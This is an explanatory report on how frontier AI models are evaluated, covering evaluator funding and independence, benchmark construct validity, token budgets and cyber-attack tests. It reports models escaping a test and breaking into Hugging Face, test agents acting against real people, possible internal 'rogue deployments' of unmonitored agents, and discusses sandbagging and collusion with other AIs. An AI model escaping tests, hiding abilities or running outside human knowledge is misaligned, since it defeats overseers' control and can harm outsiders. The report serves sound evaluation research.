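METR does not take payment from AI companies or their staff for its evaluations. It did not charge OpenAI when two METR employees and a contractor wrote a report on how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering, and it has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their employees, and some people who worked on the OpenAI evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff.

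These ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Disclosing the ties at least lets readers take them into account. Donors could remove part of the conflict by paying for METR's tokens, but they can't buy access to a model a company hasn't released.

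METR's best-known recent assessment depended on that kind of access, because testing public products could not have supported its main conclusion. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

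### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, Anthropic said it would embed staff from Accenture's Faculty to test safeguards and check whether models behave in line with human values. The staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship.

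*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already warned about this kind of conflict. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and that ignored signs of fraud. Accenture's position is not as bad, since Anthropic announced the arrangement and other evaluators are also looking at Anthropic. But Accenture could lose more than one testing contract if its report is unfavourable.

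Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators. Its October 2026 announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that six METR staff have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR and other nonprofits had planned to use their own money to try out such arrangements.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

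These terms are much better than four days with a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator can learn what the company tried and abandoned, though much of this depends on what employees feel free to say. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's claim that staff were now afraid to talk to evaluators.

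Embedded evaluators have no power to stop a release either. Leicht warned that if companies keep releasing models after worrying results, everyone will get used to ignoring them. He wanted evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, which could range from no release to unrestricted release and need not come from the evaluators themselves.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the assessors. They estimated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An evaluator could then publish a critical report without losing its next contract. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term. But a fund would not get evaluators more time with a model unless membership required companies to provide it.

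### Whether money or access is scarcer

For tests of unreleased models, access was clearly scarcer than money for most of 2026. Another $1 million from a donor in the week SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra could not have bought the fifth day that OpenAI had promised. Money could have made up for some of the lost time, because with enough notice SecureBio could have hired more experts to work in parallel.

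The embedded arrangements give evaluators more access, but they also create more work for the same few people. If the six METR evaluators at Anthropic are full-time staff, they make up more than a tenth of METR's workforce, and METR has to supply people for OpenAI as well. More funding helps only as fast as METR can find and train new staff, and people with the right skills can often earn more at an AI company.

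Research on evaluation methodology depends much less on companies' cooperation. McFadyen and colleagues learned a lot about token budgets by varying the conditions on existing benchmarks. Anyone with enough money for tokens can run similar experiments on released models, or fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Work on biology and hacking is harder because released models refuse many of the tasks. Outsiders also cannot study sabotage inside a company unless the company gives them access.

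Much of this research lacks researchers and people willing to pay them. Commercial customers pay for little of it, so a large share falls to METR and a few other nonprofits. Their growth will ease the shortage of methods only if they spend enough of the new money on developing them. Embedded work takes researchers' time away from this, such as when they spend a month checking Anthropic's safeguards instead of working out how to measure an elicitation gap.

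## Whether existing benchmarks measure what they claim

An evaluator with plenty of time, money and access can still use the wrong test. If a set of multiple-choice questions about viruses mostly measures skill at multiple-choice questions, a low score is weak evidence that the model could not help someone grow a virus. The saturation argument assumes that buyers pay for tests that can support inability arguments. This is true only if the tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure.

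### How to test a test

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to, in the 1950s because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from people's answers. Checking a test starts with defining what it is supposed to measure. "Skill in biology" could mean remembering facts, designing experiments or working out why an experiment failed, and a model might be good at one of these and poor at the others.

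The test then needs tasks that represent the whole ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems does not predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

The remaining checks compare scores across tests. Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different abilities should agree less closely, which they call discriminant validity. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several abilities, each in several formats, so that researchers can separate the effect of the ability from that of the format.

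Suppose 30 models take four biology tests. Two cover factual knowledge and two cover troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed), with one multiple-choice test and one written test for each ability. The table gives invented correlations between the models' rankings on the tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Troubleshooting, multiple choice | Troubleshooting, written | Knowledge, multiple choice |
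|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, written | 0.55 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.50 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The correlation of 0.55 between the two troubleshooting tests is weak evidence that either measures troubleshooting, because tests that share neither an ability nor a format already correlate at about 0.48. Sharing an ability adds only about 0.1 to that, while sharing a format adds about 0.35. The tests mostly measure how well a model handles the format, so an evaluator learns little from them about troubleshooting.

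Even a test that passes these checks may not support an inability argument. A safety case concerns the level that one model has reached, and correlations reflect only the order of the models. Two tests could rank all 30 models identically and both be so hard, for reasons unrelated to biology, that a dangerous model fails them. To catch this, someone has to compare the scores with what people can do with the model's help.

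### What the authors of 445 benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not introduce a test of what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measured, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors concluded.

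About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested, such as definitions of "harmlessness". The paper's appendix counts slightly more contested definitions than agreed ones, so "about half" is a safer summary. If the main figures are right, only about 41 percent of the benchmarks measure something with a widely agreed definition.

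Nearly half of the papers (46.6 percent) gave no evidence of construct validity. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers usually cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Twenty-three papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, although the reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks realistic already.

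These figures are approximate, because judging a benchmark takes some interpretation. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test may also be good even if the paper describing it offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues concluded that GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid for that subject. But they also found that the GSM8K paper did not analyse the models' mistakes, and that scores have probably risen over time partly because the questions leaked into models' training data.

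The review ends with eight recommendations and a checklist:

- Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
- Remove unrelated demands, such as a strict answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the ability, not whichever are easiest to collect.
- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Check for leaked questions and keep some tasks private.
- Report uncertainty.
- Study the models' errors.
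- Argue explicitly that the test measures what it is meant to.

Most of this is good practice that needs no new research. Benchmark developers can already define the ability they are testing and report error bars, so grants for methodology would not fix the most common failings. Conferences or funders might do more by refusing benchmarks that lack a completed checklist.

### What happened when 53 models took 56 tests

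In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, a comparison that benchmark authors mostly skip. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what each one's authors said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests.

They first dropped eight benchmarks, four because they barely separated the models and four because the answer format distorted the results. One of the latter required single-word replies, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not answer these correctly, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

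Among the capability benchmarks that remained, those in the same group ranked models in similar orders. But reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with each other. Reasoning and knowledge may not be separate abilities in these models, or stronger models may do better on everything, which would hide real differences between the two. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

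Safety benchmarks correlated much less with one another. Within the groups for bias, refusal and detecting unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The tests may still be sound, since a model might refuse to help with weapons but help with fraud, and two valid tests of "refusal" would then give different results. But a buyer who tests a model on one refusal benchmark learns little about how it would do on another.

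Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. As in the invented example, format had the larger effect, with about twice the weight of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they compared only two formats, tests that an AI model graded and all others, sharing an AI grader had a weight of 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer had any detectable positive effect. This is a problem for evaluators, who use AI graders to score the open-ended answers that multiple choice cannot capture.

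Some tests appear to measure something other than what they claim to. BBQ, for example, is a test of social bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. In recent commercial releases, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

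The method can also support a test's claims. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that reject harmless requests, a fault that ordinary refusal benchmarks miss. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these benchmarks, as expected if the two kinds of test measure different things. It probably helped that the researchers were trying to fill a specific gap.

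### Separating ability from size

Correlations show that tests overlap, but not which abilities the scores reflect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) tries to estimate those abilities directly, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

Larger models do better on nearly all of the puzzles, so a standard search for common abilities tends to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects the model's size. Kearns therefore builds size into the model. In simplified form,

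B = L(w · log n) + E

where B is the table of scores and n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that set a model's size. The weights w describe how fast each ability grows with size, and L describes how much each kind of puzzle draws on each ability. The error term E absorbs quirks such as odd wording, so that they do not distort the estimated abilities. Kearns first transforms the scores so that performance follows an S-shaped curve, from random guessing at the bottom to a perfect score at the top.

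In the standard analysis, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation shared among the puzzles. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent, which looks more like distinct abilities. The S-shaped curve seems to account for most of the difference, because a version of the model with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent. Kearns attributes the difference to separating size from ability.

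Kearns also withheld each of the 19 kinds of puzzle in turn and used the abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for model size alone. Kearns's method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 kinds of puzzle, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single kind accounts for about 70 percent of the average gain.

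Kearns calls this the first viable way to quantify construct validity, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Good predictions here would show that the estimated abilities carry over from some multiple-choice puzzles to others, but not whether they carry over to real work. The thesis also includes no safety tests.

### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

A valid test can still mislead readers who look only at the average score. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so researchers can check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

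The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Some drop is inevitable, because a model with 97 percent accuracy and independent errors has an 89 percent chance of getting four answers in a row right. The results also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because each family of variants is based on a question that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Even so, a business that wants to automate a routine task would learn more from the consistency score than from single-try accuracy.

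All five models scored 100 percent when they needed to succeed only once in four tries, so their wrong answers came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Other errors seem harder to remove. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. An evaluator who gave a model a larger token budget on an image-based laboratory test might therefore see little improvement, but could not assume the same of a written test.

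### How much of this applies to dangerous capabilities

These studies barely cover dangerous-capability tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed conference papers, so they left out most of the tests that companies and government institutes build for themselves. Kearns used puzzles, and Kelly and colleagues used everyday questions.

Of the 56 benchmarks in the comparison by Desai and colleagues, only WMDP, a multiple-choice test related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, appears to cover dangerous knowledge. The researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so it could not have scored above 33.4 percent, and random guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The model's score therefore mostly reflects its refusals. Companies that test helpful-only models avoid this particular mistake.

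There are reasons to expect some dangerous-capability tests to do better. In cybersecurity, an evaluator can often test the harmful act itself on a system that nobody uses. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a current web browser, the result was direct evidence that the test measured the ability to break into browsers. Bean and colleagues also cite as a model of good practice a 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities by Phuong and others, who defined the abilities clearly and repeated their trials. Phuong and others found that the highest scores came from answers the models rarely gave, which meant that the models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one try.

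Biology is harder because evaluators can't responsibly test the whole harmful act, so they test harmless parts of it instead. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists "benchmark coverage and construct validity" among the caveats on its chemical and biological tests. The tests cover knowledge and experimental design, but not every other ability that could help someone in practice. This is a serious caveat for any argument that a model is unable to help someone cause harm, since the model could fail both kinds of test and still help with something they leave out.

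The closest thing to a validity review of dangerous AI behaviour is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to people losing control of an AI system, including strategic deception and self-copying. Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the results would hold in real use (external validity). They settled disagreements by majority vote.

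No study rated high on external validity, and the only two studies on self-copying had opposite results. Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall, meaning there is some evidence with serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. Their findings apply only partly to capability evaluations, because several of the eight properties are tendencies rather than capabilities, and the studies used models released up to mid-2025. The ratings also involve judgement. Stricter scoring would have changed the rating for situational awareness from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring would have changed it to "weakly plausible".

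Uuk and colleagues add that it may be impossible to test for the most dangerous properties both responsibly and with high external validity. A researcher can't release a model onto the internet to find out whether it would copy itself from server to server. If Uuk and colleagues are right, more spending on benchmarks would not remove this limit, and evaluators will have to use good substitutes and report honestly how those differ from real conditions.

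Flaws in a test also matter differently depending on what the score is for.

| Flaw | Usual effect on the score | Effect on an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Questions leaked into training data | Too high | Errs towards caution |
| Strict or confusing answer format | Too low | False reassurance |
| Refusals counted as wrong answers | Too low | False reassurance |
| Tasks cover only part of the ability | Could be either | May miss the part an attacker needs |

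Much of the criticism of benchmarks is about inflated scores, because critics worry that companies oversell their models. A safety evaluator should usually worry more about scores that are too low. When a benchmark is used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, hiding the questions from developers therefore matters less than it does in a product comparison, and checking the benchmark's format and coverage matters more.

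### Whether evaluators use the new methods

A defender of the saturation argument can reply that buyers are already paying to fix these problems. AISI staff helped write the review of 445 benchmarks. Several Microsoft Research employees worked on the comparison of 56 benchmarks, though charitable funders, including Coefficient Giving, also supported some of that team. Google's own staff produced Humanity's First Exam.

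The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also released statistical tools, including HiBayES, which was published in May 2025 and is listed on the institute's *Science of Evaluations* page. HiBayES applies hierarchical statistical models to test results. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks, and half of the 400 attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. But attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If they correlate at 0.5 (an invented figure), the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the standard error is nearly 6 points. A hierarchical model estimates the variation between attempts and between tasks separately, so it doesn't overstate the precision of the results.

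In July 2025 AISI followed this with a framework that estimates how reliable AI graders are while also answering a study's main question. This addresses a real weakness, given how strongly AI graders affected the rankings in the work by Desai and colleagues. But a perfectly reliable grader can still give high scores to bad answers, such as a confidently written laboratory protocol that would not work.

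Companies have begun to sell similar ideas. Trismik, a British startup, applies psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, to AI models. A standard psychometric technique, item response theory, estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability on a common scale. An evaluator can then skip questions that are far too easy or too hard for a model and get a similar estimate from a shorter test. Shorter tests cost less to run, which gives customers a reason to pay for the service.

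However, these products and tools mostly improve precision, so a shorter version of a poor biology test would cost less to run but give the same misleading answer. Item response theory in its simplest form also assumes all the questions measure a single ability, and Desai and colleagues warn that many benchmarks probably do not meet that assumption.

There is little direct evidence on how many evaluators use the new methods. The papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed came out before AISI's tools, so the 16 percent figure does not measure their uptake. AISI's page describes the tools but does not identify who has adopted them.

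In September 2026, Desai and colleagues wrote that "few, if any" benchmarks had been tested for construct validity. Companies were still reporting BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias, although other researchers had linked it to reasoning in 2023. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that companies rely on benchmarks to promote their models no less than before, despite growing awareness of the benchmarks' flaws. Its evidence is mainly prominent cases, such as Meta's use of different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks. These cases make the claim plausible but don't measure how much companies across the field rely on benchmarks.

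Reporting has improved in places. Humanity's First Exam follows several recommendations from the 2025 review. Each question targets a single skill, close variants check that a correct answer wasn't luck, the results include confidence intervals, and Google has kept about 80 percent of the questions private. But this is only one general benchmark from a wealthy company, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

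Few authors check convergent and discriminant validity, probably because nobody requires it. Companies can publish scores and researchers can publish benchmarks without this evidence. Cost does not explain the omission. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips for their full comparison, which is a small expense for an AI company. They have published the data, so anyone who develops a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings for much less.

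Checking dangerous-capability scores against what people achieve with a model's help costs far more, because evaluators must recruit participants and give them harmless versions of dangerous tasks. This comparison matters most for arguments that a model can't help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic asked for large trials of this kind in 2024, so at least one buyer wanted them. AISI's statistical tools and commercial psychometrics can't replace these trials.

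## How far evaluations understate what models can do

A test can measure the right ability and still understate it. Even a valid hacking test will give a low score to a model that is good at hacking if the evaluator stops every attempt early. The third premise of the saturation argument therefore depends partly on buyers paying to measure how much tests understate ability. AISI published some detailed measurements of this in 2026.

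### When a score limits a risk

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation strictly. The result has to be an upper bound on the harm that particular models would do in a particular setting. Getting such a bound takes four steps:

1. Choose a risk metric, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task, a safe exercise that resembles the harmful activity or includes its easier parts.
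3. Elicit the best performance the model could reach on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the original risk.

Construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, matters most when evaluators build a proxy task and extrapolate from the results. But even a perfect proxy task gives no upper bound on what a model can do if the evaluators did too little to draw out its best performance.

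Redwood separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to estimate the most a human attacker could do with the model, for example by having a hundred contractors stand in for lone terrorists. Scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so the developer has to repeat these tests from time to time. The other is to estimate the most the model might do by itself if something in real use triggered behaviour that never appeared in testing.

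Redwood describes two ways to pursue the second purpose. The one that takes less effort is to prompt a helpful-only model. This gives a bound only if the developer has listed the ways the model might underperform, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. That training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up throughout, but it might miss a habit of failing only a few strategically important tests, because that habit might never show up during training. To argue that a model has no such habit, the developer could show that the model cannot devise the strategy, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it does not fail easy questions while passing hard ones.

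The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This works if a model that holds back on the test also holds back during training, and if the training then removes the habit. Redwood gives an example where the first condition fails. A developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, including colluding with other AI systems. A model that holds back only on collusion would not hold back during training, so the training would not remove the habit.

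The training itself can fail when the model is better at the task than the people supervising it. They cannot demonstrate work as good as the model's best, and if they also fail to recognise such work, the training does not penalise mediocre attempts. In reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, a model could also avoid trying good strategies, so training would never reinforce them. Redwood thinks people can often fix this by suggesting strategies for the model to try.

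In its post, Redwood worries less about models that cleverly sabotage their own training than about "more boring failures". In 2026, AISI measured one such failure, in which evaluators were stopping runs too soon.

### Time horizons

AISI reported much of its evidence as time horizons, a measure that METR introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a given probability. It indicates how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

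METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

The constants a and b are estimated from the data. The 50 percent horizon is the value of t at which a − b·ln t equals 0. The 80 percent horizon is the value at which the same expression equals ln 4, so it is always shorter. If b is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of eight hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours. AISI uses the 80 percent horizon and applies it only to narrow hacking tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with METR's headline numbers for software.

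The measure depends heavily on how long tasks take humans, which can be uncertain. AISI has published estimates of both 14 hours and roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. METR's measure also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted it on 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

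### What larger budgets revealed in cybersecurity

Token caps keep tests affordable, and they used to have little effect on the results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) explains that earlier models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly added cost without raising success rates.

To check whether this was still true, AISI and the testing firm Irregular each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks, with far larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

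AISI acknowledges that the result covers only hacking, does not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, and comes from too few runs to estimate exact success rates.

Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates what this could mean with a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings (log₂ 25), so the 25-point gain is about 5.4 points per doubling.

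Suppose a safety team treated a 20 percent success rate as dangerous. It would clear this model if it tested at 2 million tokens per attempt, but the model would reach 20 percent at about 14 million. Raising the success rate from 30 to 50 percent would take another 3.7 doublings, to roughly 650 million tokens per attempt, if the trend continued that far.

In July AISI converted its results into time horizons. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's estimated horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

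A token cap first hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks, because they need the most tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens required rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. Tasks that would take a person an hour took a model millions of tokens, and AISI expects week-long tasks to take billions.

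The cap also affected the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate, made with the smaller budget, that horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60 percent steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. The two estimates cover different periods, so the 2.9-month figure is only a rough guide, but the difference would matter to a government planning its cyber defences.

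The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that AISI's longest task in this suite took a person 12 hours, and that models without the cap succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve past the data. METR calls its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

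Other evidence also suggests that evaluations with limited token budgets understate what models can do. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models on 291 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, based on AISI's two simulated networks, reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

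*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did find that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period, though that number has grown over time. The two findings are compatible, because a curve still rising at 100 million tokens could flatten later. Both mean that a token budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

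A test published on December 1, 2026 shows that a limit of 50 million tokens can already be too low. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 50 million would therefore have caused at least half of its successful runs to fail.

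The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, a better scaffold or human guidance might well have produced faster or cheaper attacks. But the test was also easier in some ways, because it had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

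### Where larger budgets added little

In a technical paper, AISI measured how much models gained when evaluators used larger budgets than published tests typically do. The table below draws on the results of McFadyen and colleagues. Its last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end), tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
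|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

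Common evaluation practice understated what models could do in mathematics and expert knowledge, though the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and is uncertain by about 11 points either way. In software, the more generous published tests already captured most of what the models could do under this setup. The small gain on Terminal-Bench is a little misleading, because the study raised the budget for that test by only about a third and scores were still climbing steeply when the runs ended.

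On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

Models can exceed even this plateau, which applies to a single long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of HealthBench answers that met their standard rose from 50 to 78 percent. To benefit in practice, a user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers, which a novice asking about medicine often could not do.

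Each attempt also needs enough tokens. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the token budget into ten shorter attempts beat one long attempt only near the largest budgets tested. The newest models generally gained least from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance may have to try both approaches.

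In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models solved more capture-the-flag challenges when given more money to spend, but they did not get meaningfully better at investigating attacks as defenders. Tests with tight spending caps may therefore understate AI's help to attackers more than its help to defenders.

None of these studies covers weapons-related biology. A novice who follows a model's laboratory instructions gets slow and unreliable feedback, so the situation looks more like HealthBench than hacking. If so, larger token budgets would add less in biology, and the elicitation gap there would depend more on refusals, specialised tools and fine-tuning. This is a guess based on a rough similarity, and it needs an experimental test.

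### What a full test costs

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average hacking run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs. At the average cost, that comes to about $5,350 per model. Even at $60 per run, the total would be about $32,000.

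Ruling out rare successes costs more. It takes 299 straight failures to rule out a one-in-a-hundred success rate. That many attempts would cost about $3,000 for a single task and $320,000 for all 107 tasks. On Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, they would cost about $50,000.

These sums are small for AISI, which has around £60 million a year, and tiny for the companies that build the models. If AISI or a developer reports a hacking score from a test run on a small budget, lack of money is probably not the reason the budget was small.

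Money matters more to academics and small nonprofits. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post, joelbkr and others at METR argue that benchmark authors often cannot justify the cost of adequate runs. Each task in WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, would take a person a few hours, worth hundreds of dollars, while models get a few dollars per run. Another benchmark, PostTrainBench, gives models ten hours. Several stopped after two to four, even though longer runs tended to score higher. A larger budget alone would not have fixed that, because someone has to notice that the model is stopping early and change the setup.

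Costs will also grow as tasks get larger. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. Testing one model with 535 runs of that size would cost about $1.2 million, which few nonprofits could afford for every new release.

Researchers may be able to avoid some of this cost. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. A government could use such short runs to check cheaply whether a new model is better than the last. They are less useful for an inability argument, because it was hard to predict from the data on older models which new tasks the newer ones would solve.

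Staff time and security limit the best-funded evaluators more than tokens do. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. One engineer's pay over that time would probably buy a few hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. METR skips some model releases, citing limited capacity. AISI had to pause its riskiest hacking tests for several weeks after agents with internet access acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given the agents that access because a real attacker would have it. Tighter controls make the tests safer but could make it harder to match what an attacker can do.

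### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

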